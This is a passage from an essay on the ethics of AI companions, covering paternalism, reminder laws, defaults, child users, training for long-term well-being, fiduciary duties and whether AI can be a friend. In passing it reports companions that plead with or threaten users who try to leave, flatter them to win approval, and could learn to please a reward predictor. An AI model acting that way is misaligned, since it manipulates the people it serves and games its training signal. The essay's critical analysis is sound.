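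Not everyone uses an AI companion to get help with a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 404 regular companion users in which enjoyment and curiosity about chatbots were the most common reasons for continuing to use them. A defender of user choice would say that these people don't need a therapeutic reason, just as people don't need one to play chess every evening.

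What users say about their companions is better evidence of why they value them than of how the companions affect them. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults, participants felt that their relationships met their mental health needs, but one admitted that it was sometimes hard to tell the right answer from the one they wanted to hear. This is a serious gap in the argument from consequences. It matters less for the argument from autonomy, since people don't normally have to prove that a friendship is good for them to keep it.

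### Prejudice against unusual relationships

Mill thought that the rules a society enforces come largely from its "likings and dislikings", which people then mistake for morality. Dworkin's 1972 list of existing paternalistic laws includes examples such as laws against homosexual conduct between consenting adults in private and laws that kept women out of certain jobs. People who defended these laws said they were for the good of those they restricted, and were often confident that they knew what a healthy life looked like.

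Others judge people with AI partners with some of the same confidence. According to *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), users hide their relationships from friends and family to avoid being labelled "delusional". One person interviewed by Lee and colleagues had told family members that the AI was for business. Some users also judge themselves. In *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), several participants worried that their attachment was shameful or unhealthy. The blogger scantra, in *More Than a Mirror*, complains that commentators build theories about these relationships without talking to the people in them. Scantra describes two years with the chatbot Claude, which disagreed at length about assisted dying and ended four heated conversations that scantra wanted to continue. This is one person's account, but it doesn't fit the common picture of a companion that only agrees.

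Stigma around AI romance isn't universal. *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025) found no evidence of it among its interviewees, who shared their AI romances enthusiastically on social media. But people who felt ashamed would probably have been less likely to post.

A prejudiced critic can still be right. If a man's brother finds his AI girlfriend disgusting and also thinks she is isolating him, the disgust is not evidence either way about whether she is. The history of intolerance is a good reason to ask the brother for evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring the evidence he has. The comparison with same-sex couples also has a weakness, because those couples are two people, while a companion is a product sold by a company with its own interests. One can defend a user's right to an unusual attachment without defending everything the company does to strengthen it.

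### When protection hurts

Some laws, including ones in New York and California, require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. In a 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that these reminders protect people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. They argue that many such users confide in it because it is not human and will not mock them, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more and become more attached. It could also deepen the loneliness of someone who feels that only the companion supports them. In the worst case, they fear, it could encourage thoughts of dying to join the companion.

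There is good evidence that people know they are talking to a machine. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, 98 per cent of participants who had seen no AI label said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. Companion users often combine this knowledge with strong feelings, a state that *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* calls "dual consciousness". In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, even the most attached group of users rated their companion's ability to feel at 3.94 on a seven-point scale, just under the midpoint. Soft paternalists usually step in only when someone has misunderstood the facts, which most of these people don't seem to have done.

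The claim that reminders cause harm has less support. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo base their argument on related research and call for studies of when reminders help and when they hurt. Evidence on interrupted conversations comes mainly from users' accounts. Some of the people Lee and colleagues studied said safety features had taken away a safe space, and one felt mocked for "oversharing". Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users and likewise heard that safety mechanisms stigmatised the people they were meant to protect. However, those users rejected deregulation as well as prohibition.

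These findings count against badly timed or repeated warnings, but not against honest information. Dworkin does not regard truthful advertising laws as paternalistic, because they tell people what they would want to know before choosing. A provider could serve Ruth's freedom to choose by explaining clearly at sign-up what a companion is, what it remembers and how the company makes money from it. Interrupting her with the same notice while she is crying would tell her nothing new.

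### Whether dependence makes the choice less voluntary

Soft paternalism may permit more interference than its supporters expect. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines it as allowing interference only when a person has not chosen the act "in a substantially voluntary way". Someone can understand that a companion is software and still be unable to leave it. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI but did so because there seemed to be no one else. Staying is hardly a free choice under the kind of pressure described in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, where companions invented needs that only the user could meet and one threatened suicide if the user ended the relationship.

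Dworkin distinguishes three kinds of smokers. Some do not know the risks, and for them he recommends education and warnings. Others know the risks and want to stop but lack the willpower. He sees no theoretical problem with restrictions that help them do what they already want, although the same restrictions would bind smokers who are content. The hardest cases are people who know the facts but give too little weight to a distant danger. A companion user who has tried several times to cut down resembles the smoker who wants to stop. If Ruth is happy with her evenings and vaguely aware that her friendships are fading, she is closer to the smoker who discounts the future.

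A defender of user choice can reply that strong attachment does not by itself make a choice involuntary. Many people would be distraught without their husband or wife, but we don't conclude that they stay against their will. Distress after an outage could show that the user depends on the companion too much, or simply that losing contact hurts. Better signs of a problem would be that the user repeatedly tries and fails to leave, or says they wish they could. Even then, a limit that the user can choose to switch on might be enough. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he later begged for release, and Dworkin accepts such restrictions because the person asked for them in advance. Ruth could ask her companion to end their talks at eleven, even if she asks to continue when the time comes.

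When the pressure comes from the companion, there is also a case for restricting the provider instead of the user. Ruth could still talk all night if companions were banned from pleading or making threats when she says goodbye. If users never agreed to such treatment, the ban wouldn't need a paternalistic justification, because it would protect them from harm by someone else.

Dworkin would allow stronger interference mainly where a choice is dangerous, far-reaching and hard to reverse, or where someone makes it under great stress. He suggests cooling-off periods for such cases. Talking to a companion is easy to stop, at least at first, but leaving a marriage on its advice is much harder to undo. Even in serious cases, he puts a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and requires them to use the least restrictive measure that works. By those standards, dependence can justify a pause, a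 question or help with giving up the companion. The evidence so far would not justify forbidding a contented adult to have one.

### Whether defaults steer users anyway

Even if a provider leaves the choice to the user, someone has to decide how Ruth's companion behaves before she has asked for anything, including whether it challenges her and whether it ends each message with a question. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler make this point about choices in general. A school cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and students tend to take that food. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the person arranging the food might as well help students choose what they would themselves want, without removing any options. They call this approach libertarian paternalism and such arrangements nudges.

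No companion can be perfectly neutral, but it doesn't follow that every default is equally respectful. One useful test, which Dworkin discusses in his encyclopedia entry, is whether a person would reject an influence if they became aware of it. Ruth might not mind that her companion mentions Dana because its makers want users to keep their friends. She would probably mind if it ended every message with a question to keep her online. Dworkin also distinguishes knowing that a feature exists from knowing why someone put it there and how it works. Telling people these things need not make a default ineffective. In one study of end-of-life care, a default kept its effect after the researchers explained that they had chosen it because defaults usually work.

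Being able to change a setting protects users less than it might seem, because people tend to leave defaults alone. It would be better to ask new users during set-up whether they want the companion to disagree with them, and to ask again after a few months. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from universities and AI companies, supports something similar. It contrasts "consented guidance", where people authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets the goals. Ruth's answer might change under the companion's influence, but asking her is still more respectful than guessing what she wants.

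### Why children are different

Mill excluded children from his principle and said that others must protect them from their own actions as well as from outside harm. Dworkin explains that children lack some of the abilities needed for fully rational decisions, particularly the ability to wait for a reward. A companion that is always available and welcoming tests that ability. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user described having a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable. Others felt guilty about their reliance or said that it distracted them from school.

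According to Dworkin, a parent who restricts a child is betting that the child will later see that the restriction was wise. That bet is reasonable with a 12-year-old, who is still developing the judgement needed to approve, but an adult can approve or refuse now. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who wants to restrict an adult like Ruth, and on anyone who wants to give a 12-year-old an AI girlfriend.

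Age is a crude measure of judgement. Some 17-year-olds are more sensible than some 40-year-olds, and a lonely teenager might gain as much from a companion as the students in the Replika survey said they did, though that survey included nobody under 18. Age limits also burden adults, who may have to prove their age before a private conversation. Eom and colleagues think age limits are worthwhile given how vulnerable adolescents are, but point out that the limits leave the product's design unchanged for everyone else. The argument for a fixed age is that adults don't have to pass a test of whether they are mature enough to choose.

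That protection is important because people are tempted to treat adults as children when their choices look immature. Mill himself did this when he exempted "backward" societies along with children, and called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improved them. People who describe companion users as too lonely or too damaged to decide for themselves risk making a similar mistake.

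## The case for building companions around long-term well-being

Ruth can choose only among the companions that providers build, and providers train most of them on quick judgements of single replies. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that every provider of a large language model offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term well-being. The mode should be easy to find and optional. They would judge it by outcomes days, weeks or months after a conversation, such as whether people regret what they did, make progress toward their goals or get on better with others.

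Anderson and colleagues compare the mode to the people we trust for advice. A good mentor doesn't praise every idea, and a good therapist doesn't accept every story a client tells. People go back to them partly because they are willing to say unwelcome things. Anderson and colleagues would keep ordinary training for coding, summaries and other work whose quality a user can judge at once. They are concerned with relationships, habits and hard decisions, where a reply that pleases someone at the time may not help them.

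### When, who and how

Any way of training a chatbot settles three matters, according to Anderson and colleagues, even if the provider has never discussed them.

*When* is the period over which success is measured. Under ordinary training, a reply succeeds if the user approves of it straight away. In a well-being mode, success would depend on the later results of a whole series of conversations. For example, Ruth's approval tonight would matter less than whether she is glad in March about how she treated her sister.

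*Who* covers the people whose interests count, at present mostly the user. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to others and on damage to shared facts, and would check whether the system flatters some groups of users while challenging others. This would give Ruth's sister some protection, which she lacks under socioaffective alignment. But if the limits applied only in a mode that users can decline, Ruth could remove that protection without her sister having a say. Limits on harm to other people would therefore have to apply in every mode.

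Most assistants now do what the user asks unless a safety rule prevents it. In a well-being mode, the user would choose one of three roles for the assistant: a concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks them through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters. The assistant could disagree, but it would have to give its reasons, and the user could overrule it.

Suppose Ruth asks at midnight for a message telling her sister that she isn't coming for Easter. The concierge writes a short, polite one. The collaborator asks what she hopes her sister will do when she reads it. Ruth says she wants her sister to notice that she is hurt, then sees that her draft mentions only a busy month at work, so they rewrite it together. The coach reminds Ruth that in the autumn she said she wanted to get on better with her sister. It says this message may make things worse and suggests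 waiting until morning. If Ruth still wants to send the message, the coach helps her write it.

None of these roles is best every time. If Ruth has been thinking about Easter for weeks, the coach's objection will only annoy her. If she is furious and exhausted, the concierge may help her do something she regrets the next morning. The right role can also change partway through a conversation. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of users who told a chatbot that they were distressed and losing sleep, while it kept collaborating enthusiastically. They want a coach to change what it does as a conversation develops, not just take a sterner tone.

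### The credit-assignment problem

One reason providers don't already train companions on later outcomes is that many of them earn more when people keep talking. Another is that when a result comes long after the actions that led to it, it is hard to know which actions were responsible. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the credit-assignment problem.

Suppose Ruth's companion sends her 30 replies an evening on 300 evenings a year. Over those 9,000 replies, the provider might learn one relevant fact, which is whether she and her sister are speaking. That signal is sparse and also noisy, because the sisters may have made up when the nephew recovered, whatever the companion wrote. A thumbs-up, by contrast, arrives within seconds and applies to one reply. Training adjusts a model according to the available signals, so frequent, immediate ones tend to influence it most. The companion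 then gets better at earning approval, while nobody measures how Ruth's life is going.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's mixed signals mean anything. Each time, the assistant answers that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply may be sensible, but over several weeks the replies can delay the user from looking honestly at the situation. A rater who sees one reply at a time will never mark them down for this.

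They describe three kinds of training signal that could help, each requiring more effort than the last. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider the other person's view, or offers sympathy without endorsing the user's version of events. Providers can already do this, but researchers would still have to show that these features lead to better outcomes.

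A more expensive method uses a second model to predict, from an unfinished conversation, how things will turn out. The provider rewards each reply for the change it makes to the forecast. With invented numbers, suppose the predictor starts by giving Ruth a 40 per cent chance of being glad in March about how she treated her sister. A reply that asks about her nephew raises the forecast to 50 per cent and earns 0.1. A reply that calls her sister selfish cuts it to 30 per cent and loses 0.2. In March Ruth says she is glad, which counts as 1, so the last step earns the remaining 0.7. The total is

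0.1 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.6,

or the actual outcome minus the first forecast. The forecasts in between cancel out. They give the training process early information about which replies seemed to help, but the companion can't raise its total just by making the predictor more optimistic along the way. This technique, potential-based shaping, works only as well as the outcome that the provider has chosen to measure. It also needs Ruth's answer in March. If she never gives one and the provider trains on forecasts alone, the companion may learn to please the predictor as it once learned to please raters.

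The hardest signal to collect comes from comparing whole series of conversations and preferring those that ended in less regret or greater clarity. The provider then doesn't have to work out how much each of 9,000 replies contributed to the outcome, but it must wait for the results.

Large providers could at least test a mode this way, even if training on the results proved too hard. Suppose 30 per cent of people who get soothing replies have made up with an estranged relative after three months, compared with 35 per cent of people who get challenging ones. A provider that randomly assigned people to the two modes would need answers from about 1,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. That isn't many for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The provider would learn which mode works better on average, but not which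 replies made the difference or what would be best for Ruth.

### Asking users later

Anderson and colleagues suggest asking volunteers follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Providers would first use the answers to evaluate the mode and train on them only after validating them. Researchers could use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, alongside questions about the particular decision. The app might ask Ruth in March whether she is glad she sent the Easter message and whether she and her sister are any closer.

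The answers would leave out some unhappy users. Someone who deleted the app in disgust won't get the question, and someone who lost a friend by following its advice may not want to think about it. A provider that hears mostly from contented users could conclude that its companion works well even though it has driven the others away.

Follow-ups also reduce privacy. To learn which replies helped Ruth, the provider has to keep her conversations for months and link them to her later answers. Those conversations include a good deal about her sister and nephew, who never agreed to this. Anderson and colleagues also want the system to watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, rising distress, disrupted sleep and dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. This requires continually analysing intimate conversations.

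They accept that this could encourage surveillance, and they call for follow-ups that are voluntary, collect as little data as possible and protect privacy. They also point out that providers already optimise for engagement, which has long-term effects on people's lives that no one audits. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't make the extra data harmless. The privacy risk depends heavily on what the provider wants to learn. To compare two modes, it needs to know only which mode each person used and how they answered, not what the transcripts contain. Training on individual replies requires far more data.

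### A duty to put the user first

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, starts from law instead of training. Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers are often fiduciaries, meaning they must act in the interests of someone who relies on them and could easily be exploited. Erickson argues that a chatbot that behaves like a trusted adviser should meet the same standard, and that the companies that design and run it should be legally responsible. They would have to act in good faith for the user's benefit, disclose or avoid conflicts of interest, and protect what the user confides. They could still seek engagement, but only where it didn't conflict with the user's interests.

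In one of Erickson's examples, a person asks for advice on small-business loans from a platform that has taken money from payday lenders. The platform would have to disclose that funding. As a rough test, Erickson suggests disclosure whenever a reasonable person would think the agent was compromised. A companion app that earns money from late-night conversations has the same kind of conflict whenever Ruth wonders whether to go to bed.

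One advantage of a duty to put users' interests first is that some violations are clear without measuring anyone's well-being. If a provider tests several replies to "goodnight" and chooses the one that keeps users talking longest, it is putting its own interests first, and people can object before the long-term effects are known. The duty would also protect every user, including those who would never turn on a special mode.

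The duty of loyalty does less to prevent honest mistakes. A provider with no conflict of interest might still train its companion on quick ratings and end up with one that flatters users, and fiduciaries don't have to be perfect. The duty limits what a provider may do for its own gain, while the well-being mode's follow-up measures can reveal that a well-meant companion isn't helping.

"Best interests" is also vague. Erickson doesn't want companions to be overprotective. An agent could answer a question about vaping and mention the risks, and would refuse only egregious requests. Erickson suggests considering how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it affects other people. Under that approach, Ruth's companion might warn her once about the Easter message and then write it. Erickson answers the complaint that such a duty is unworkable by arguing that law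 firms and medical offices could say the same, yet they manage. But courts would have little to go on at first, because there is no body of practice for artificial friends comparable to the long-established professional standards for doctors and lawyers.

### Aiming at flourishing

The positive alignment proposal from Laukkonen and colleagues is broader than either of these. They argue that most alignment work tries to stop AI from doing harm, which sets a minimum standard but doesn't describe what a good system would be like. They compare this with twentieth-century psychology, where researchers learned a great deal about mental illness before they focused much on what makes a life go well. For example, a companion could pass every safety test, and Ruth could still understand her sister no better after a year of using it.

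Anderson and colleagues ask for one optional mode, but Laukkonen and colleagues would change how developers build models from the start. A model's initial training text would include more writing that shows people treating each other well and more ethical thought from different cultures. Later training would use records of long relationships. A companion's memory would give more weight to a user's lasting projects than to passing impulses. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that a model with positive aims will avoid flattery and similar faults without a separate rule against each one, but this is still a hypothesis.

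The difficulty is deciding what counts as flourishing. They describe four families of theory, which identify a good life with happiness, getting what one wants, certain goods such as friendship and knowledge, or developing one's character and abilities. They decline to pick one, and want users and communities to set the goals. This allows for disagreement, but developers have to choose training texts long before they have any users, and those choices will favour some ideas of a good life over others.

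Laukkonen and colleagues are more specific about measurement. They ask whether an AI system acts as a scaffold that supports people while they learn or a crutch they come to depend on. One measure they discuss, "scaffolded success," is whether the user completes a task while gaining the skill to do it alone next time. If Ruth needs less help with her tenth difficult message than with her first, she is learning. A researcher could observe this within weeks, without asking her how capable she feels. The measure suits skills such as writing to a sister better than it suits grief, where there may be nothing to master.

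### Friction by design

Some over-reliance comes from how easy a companion is to use. The friction that Kirk and colleagues suggest, such as asking Ruth for her own first sentence, protects a skill. Other kinds of friction interrupt a long or troubling conversation. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes break reminders that appear in ChatGPT during long sessions.

A reminder that depends only on time will appear to someone happily planning a novel as well as to someone in despair. Anderson and colleagues prefer steps that depend on what is happening. If Ruth asks for the fifth night in a row whether her sister hates her, the companion might slow down, point out that she keeps returning to the question, and ask whether she would like it to take a different role. It would suggest outside help only if matters became more serious. This approach should annoy fewer people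 than a timer, but it requires the monitoring that raises the privacy problem, and a companion that misreads the situation could interrupt someone who badly needs to talk.

It also matters where a companion adds friction. One that pleads with its user at goodnight makes stopping harder. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* suggests that leaving is already difficult. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classed as relevant to teenagers. Users felt guilt, grief or a sense of obligation even when they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers recommend giving users control over what the companion remembers, letting them take their data with them, and offering emotional as well as technical support when they leave. Because they searched for posts about attachment and overuse, their findings can't show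 how common such difficulties are.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say and what they measure

Two of the largest providers of general assistants have adopted parts of this case in their published aims. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI preferred instructions that users could easily override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". It revised the document in October 2026 and announced five core values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists care and human agency among them, and explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The new edition includes a default on supporting human agency. OpenAI has used "default" for behaviour that users can change, so Ruth could presumably still ask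 for plain obedience.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI restated that it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to judge which time on the site benefits users. An OpenAI staff member wrote in the newsletter post *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that ChatGPT's default personality should be warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user".

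Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long statement of the character it wants them to have, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. *Claude's Constitution* accepts reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection", meaning reliance the person would approve of after understanding it and thinking it over. An example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good and not out of compulsion.

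Anderson and colleagues want something similar, but as a separate mode rather than as normal behaviour. Askell and Carlsmith also tell Claude to respect users' decisions about their own lives and to avoid moralising. With Ruth, Claude would probably express brief concern about the Easter message and then write it.

OpenAI wrote in March that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

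Published measurements of emotional reliance are much narrower than the aims. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the update had reduced replies falling short of the company's desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. The company also created a test for emotional reliance and promised in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* to include the subject in its standard safety testing for future models.

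In that test, another language model checks whether ChatGPT's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence. This could catch a reply that urges Ruth to confide in nobody else, but it can't show whether she has stopped calling Dana. *SpecEval* (2025) tests 16 models independently of the companies, using 2,360 prompts based on the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also uses language models to score replies, and it measures how well a system follows its developer's rules, not whether those rules are good for people.

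Other evidence gives some reason to doubt that stated aims have governed how chatbots behave. Kirk and colleagues found that chatbots became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025. Their sample predates the current versions of both companies' documents, so newer models may differ. But a provider could meet every target in the published tests without knowing whether its users were better off months later. Anderson and colleagues want to close that gap.

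### Whether an opt-in coach is paternalistic

Training for well-being requires some idea of what is good for people, and critics worry that providers will impose theirs. A coach that keeps mentioning Ruth's sister could feel like a nagging relative. Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose the assistant's role, hear a brief reason for any challenge, and be able to overrule the assistant or leave the mode. The reason should refer to the user's own goals or to evidence, as in "You told me you wanted to repair this," rather than to a general principle such as "family comes first."

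These conditions address most of the objection, since interference that a person has asked for isn't paternalism in the usual sense. Anderson and colleagues concede that some paternalism remains, because defaults, labels and menu layouts still steer people. A menu that described the coach as "for people who want to grow" and the concierge as "basic" would favour the coach. They want someone to audit these choices and providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for. Otherwise a company could sell a "coach" that it had trained to keep people subscribed.

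The right to override the coach can undermine the reason for choosing it. Ruth may choose the coach on a calm Sunday because she knows how she behaves when she is angry. If she can dismiss it with one tap at midnight on Thursday, her angry decision overrides her calm one, but if she can't, she no longer controls the coach. She could instead set a delay for herself, such as a rule that changes of mode take effect the next morning. That would respect both decisions better than a permanent lock or an instant switch. The delay should not stop her from leaving the conversation.

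### Whom an opt-in mode would reach

People who switch on a coach probably already suspect that they need one, but those at greater risk may not. Many people drift from practical conversations into emotional ones and never see themselves as choosing a companion. Ruth asked for a listener, and would probably have declined a coach if the app had offered her one that evening. Someone who believes that a chatbot is helping him make a great discovery has even less reason to ask for a sceptic.

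Still, some people in serious trouble do ask for help. Anderson and colleagues cite a reported case in which a user caught in an escalating series of conversations asked the chatbot for sanity checks and admitted to growing stress, but the chatbot continued the story. A coaching mode that treated such requests as a reason to stop and reassess could have helped. Providers could also offer this mode when a worrying pattern appears, instead of leaving it in a settings menu. More people would then consider it, though those who most want comfort might still refuse.

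Anderson and colleagues' criticism of ordinary training seems to call for more than an optional extra. If training for approval harms people who bring their problems to an assistant, it will keep harming everyone who stays with the default. Anderson and colleagues keep that default because many users want an unobtrusive assistant and could resent one that pushes them to improve. Some might switch to a companion built with fewer scruples.

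Providers could better divide these protections by how much they have to assume about what makes a good life. They need to assume very little to have a companion refuse to plead with departing users, disclose conflicts of interest and not endorse claims without evidence, so they could build these protections into every mode. Challenging people about how they live requires assuming much more, and companions should do it only when invited. Ruth would then get the listener she asked for. It could tell her that two cancelled visits must have hurt, but it would not tell her that her sister doesn't care, because it can't know that.

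## The case that machine companionship cannot replace human relationships

Suppose that Ruth's provider trains her companion for her long-term well-being and succeeds. The companion doesn't flatter her or plead with her at bedtime, and after a year she is happier than she was. Several philosophers think she would still be missing something if she had spent those evenings with the companion instead of with Dana. Their dispute with defenders of AI friendship involves three claims that people often run together:

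- An AI companion is not a friend.
- A relationship with an AI companion is worth less than a friendship.
- AI companions drive out friendships.

None of these claims implies the next. A therapist isn't a friend, but in a bad month an hour of therapy may be worth more to Ruth than an evening with Dana. So a companion could be worth as much as a friend without being one. A phone call is usually worth less than a visit, but it often leads to one, so a companion could be worth less than a friend without Ruth losing any friends. Companions could also replace friendships without being worse than friends. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists as a risk that companions may one day offer healthier relationships than people can. Users might then leave their friends for companions.

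### Whether Ruth can be a friend to her companion

Most people who deny that a chatbot can be a friend point out that it doesn't care about its user. Defenders often grant this and answer that affection can go one way. The roboticist Kate Darling, for example, compares robots with pets and says that people can care for something that doesn't care back. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, agree that chatbots don't care about anyone, but they find a problem on the human side too. Their argument has three premises:

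1. Being a friend to someone involves caring about their good for its own sake.
2. It makes sense to care about a thing's good for its own sake only if the thing has a good of its own.
3. Today's AI companions have no good of their own.

Ruth therefore cannot sensibly be a friend to her companion if she understands what it is. Friendship has to go both ways, so the two of them are not friends.

Lott and Hasselberger explain the idea of "a good of its own" by comparing a car with a camel. A car is in good condition when it does what people want from a car, whereas a camel's health is good for the camel whatever anyone wants from it. They class chatbots with cars. They argue that this holds even if Ruth is attached to the character that the software plays rather than to the software, because the provider designed the character to serve people's purposes too. They imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot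 that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made the character cheerful, the product would be broken, even though the character would seem to be doing better.

It is hard to say which things have a good of their own. Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, argue that people already value rivers and ecosystems for their own sake, and that someone who lovingly restored a car might want the buyer to look after it for the car's sake. Lott and Hasselberger reasonably reply that the restorer probably cares about the car's beauty or history, which are things people see in it. The river is a harder case because nobody built it for a purpose. Lott and Hasselberger admit that they have no full account of what has a good of its own, and they leave open whether a society or a sculpture does. An AI system that could suffer would pose another problem, since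 its pain would presumably be bad for it whoever built it. They avoid this by limiting their conclusion to existing systems, which they take to have no inner life.

Weijers and Munn also reject the argument's demanding idea of friendship. They hold that two parties are friends if each wishes the other well and their interactions are mostly rewarding for both. They see warm feelings as only a sign of these things. People with depersonalisation disorder may know that they value their family without feeling it, and few of us would say they cannot have friends. Weijers and Munn think an AI system can wish someone well by having that person's good among its goals, and can find conversations rewarding by receiving good ratings. They conclude that some people are already friends with chatbots.

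The part about ratings is hard to accept, because a thumbs-up doesn't seem to benefit the software. The part about goals sets a stricter test than it first appears. Weijers and Munn say that a con artist who spends months being pleasant to a victim is not a friend, because the con artist puts the victim's welfare too low. If a provider trains a companion to keep Ruth talking even when she needs sleep, the companion fails the same test. So even on this generous account, whether the companion is Ruth's friend depends on what the provider trained it to do.

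The philosopher John Danaher makes a bolder defence in an essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. He argues that nobody has direct access to a friend's mind, so all friendships rest on how people behave. If a robot behaved exactly as a caring friend does, he says, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. But the same behaviour can be weaker evidence of care in a machine than in a person. When Dana says she is worried about Ruth, her words are evidence of concern because people who say this usually mean it. A language model can produce the same sentence because it has learned from a great deal of text by worried people, so Ruth has much less reason to take it as a sign of concern.

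### Why an equally good conversation might be worth less

Symons and Sanwoolu, in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, set aside the complaint that chatbots are poor company. They imagine a future in which AI companions have ended loneliness, public health has improved, and people prefer them to other people. They ask whether anything would be wrong, and argue that something would:

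1. The comfort, support and health benefits that relationships bring could in principle come from something else.
2. Close relationships also have a value of their own, which consists partly in special obligations to particular people.
3. AI systems cannot properly take on such obligations.

A relationship with an AI system therefore lacks this value, even if every conversation is as good as one with a person.

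To support the first premise, they imagine a pill that removes the need for company, much as drugs such as Ozempic reduce appetite. Someone who took it would no longer feel lonely but would have no more friends than before. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), raises the same issue for a whole life. It gives people any experience they like, such as making a friend, while they float in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse it and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

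Unlike someone in the tank, Ruth knows that she is talking to software, she can stop whenever she likes, and any good advice she gets is real. The thought experiment therefore gives no reason to think that her evenings are worthless. It suggests only that she wants more from a friend than the feeling of being befriended. A hedonist would deny even that, and say that people who refuse to enter the tank are making a mistake.

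Philosophers call the special obligations in the second premise agent-relative, meaning that they depend on who someone is to you. If a girl forgets her lunch, her father may bring it to her alone, even though other children at the school are equally hungry. A father who never favoured her would hardly be acting as her father. Similarly, Dana owes Ruth things that she doesn't owe a stranger.

Symons and Sanwoolu give two reasons why AI can't take on these obligations. One is that people are finite. When Dana spends an evening on the phone with Ruth, she gives up an evening with someone else, but the companion can talk to thousands of people at once without neglecting any of them. In the film *Her*, a man is shaken to learn that the AI he loves is doing this. Dana can also take Ruth's side against a colleague who wants the same promotion. If Ruth and the colleague both confide in the same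 companion, it can't favour each of them over the other.

They also argue that AI has to reduce every kind of value to one scale, because training usually adjusts a model to improve a single number. A person can ask whether a promise to feed a friend's cat matters more than a night out without first converting both into the same units. This argument is weaker than their other one, because using one number in training doesn't show that the finished model can weigh things in only one way. Evolution also favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet people came to care about promises, art and pets.

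The point about finitude is stronger, but attention isn't valuable just because someone gave something up to offer it. A retired friend with every evening free is not a worse friend than a busy one. A busy friend's call means a lot because it shows that she cares and that she chose Ruth over something else. Symons and Sanwoolu partly agree, saying that giving an AI system artificial limits on its time or attention would not be enough. Whether anyone has an obligation matters more. Ruth could blame Dana for betraying a friend if Dana repeated her secrets, but if the companion repeated them, Ruth would blame the company.

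### What Dana can give that a companion cannot

Lott and Hasselberger describe how friends' lives become intertwined, so that good news for one is good news for the other. If Ruth's friend Dana gets a job she has wanted for years, Ruth can be happy for her. An AI companion can congratulate Ruth, but it has no news of its own for her to enjoy.

**A life of her own, and the freedom to refuse.** Dana sometimes doesn't pick up, and sometimes says she has heard enough about the sister. When she stays on the phone, it is because she wants to. In *Captive friends*, Weijers (2025) notes that most AI companions cannot end the relationship, but he thinks this does not rule out friendship. He argues that people stuck in a room together forever, like the characters in Sartre's play *No Exit*, could still be friends if they wished each other well and enjoyed each other's company. But those people could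 also sulk or turn their backs, and a companion that its provider has trained to be endlessly welcoming lacks even that freedom.

Weijers thinks a companion's inability to leave can do harm, particularly when it lets users practise being abusive. He wants providers to let companions end a relationship after a warning, while allowing the user to start again with a new companion. Some systems can already end a conversation, as the blogger scantra found with Claude. Refusals like these could teach a user that there are limits, although the companion would still have nothing else to do with its time.

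**Shared history.** Ruth's companion may remember a year of conversations and jokes, which is a shared history of a kind. But Symons and Sanwoolu point out that people in close relationships also grow older together and know that their time is limited. Dana was there for events in Ruth's life and went through things too, while the companion knows about most of Ruth's life only because Ruth typed it in.

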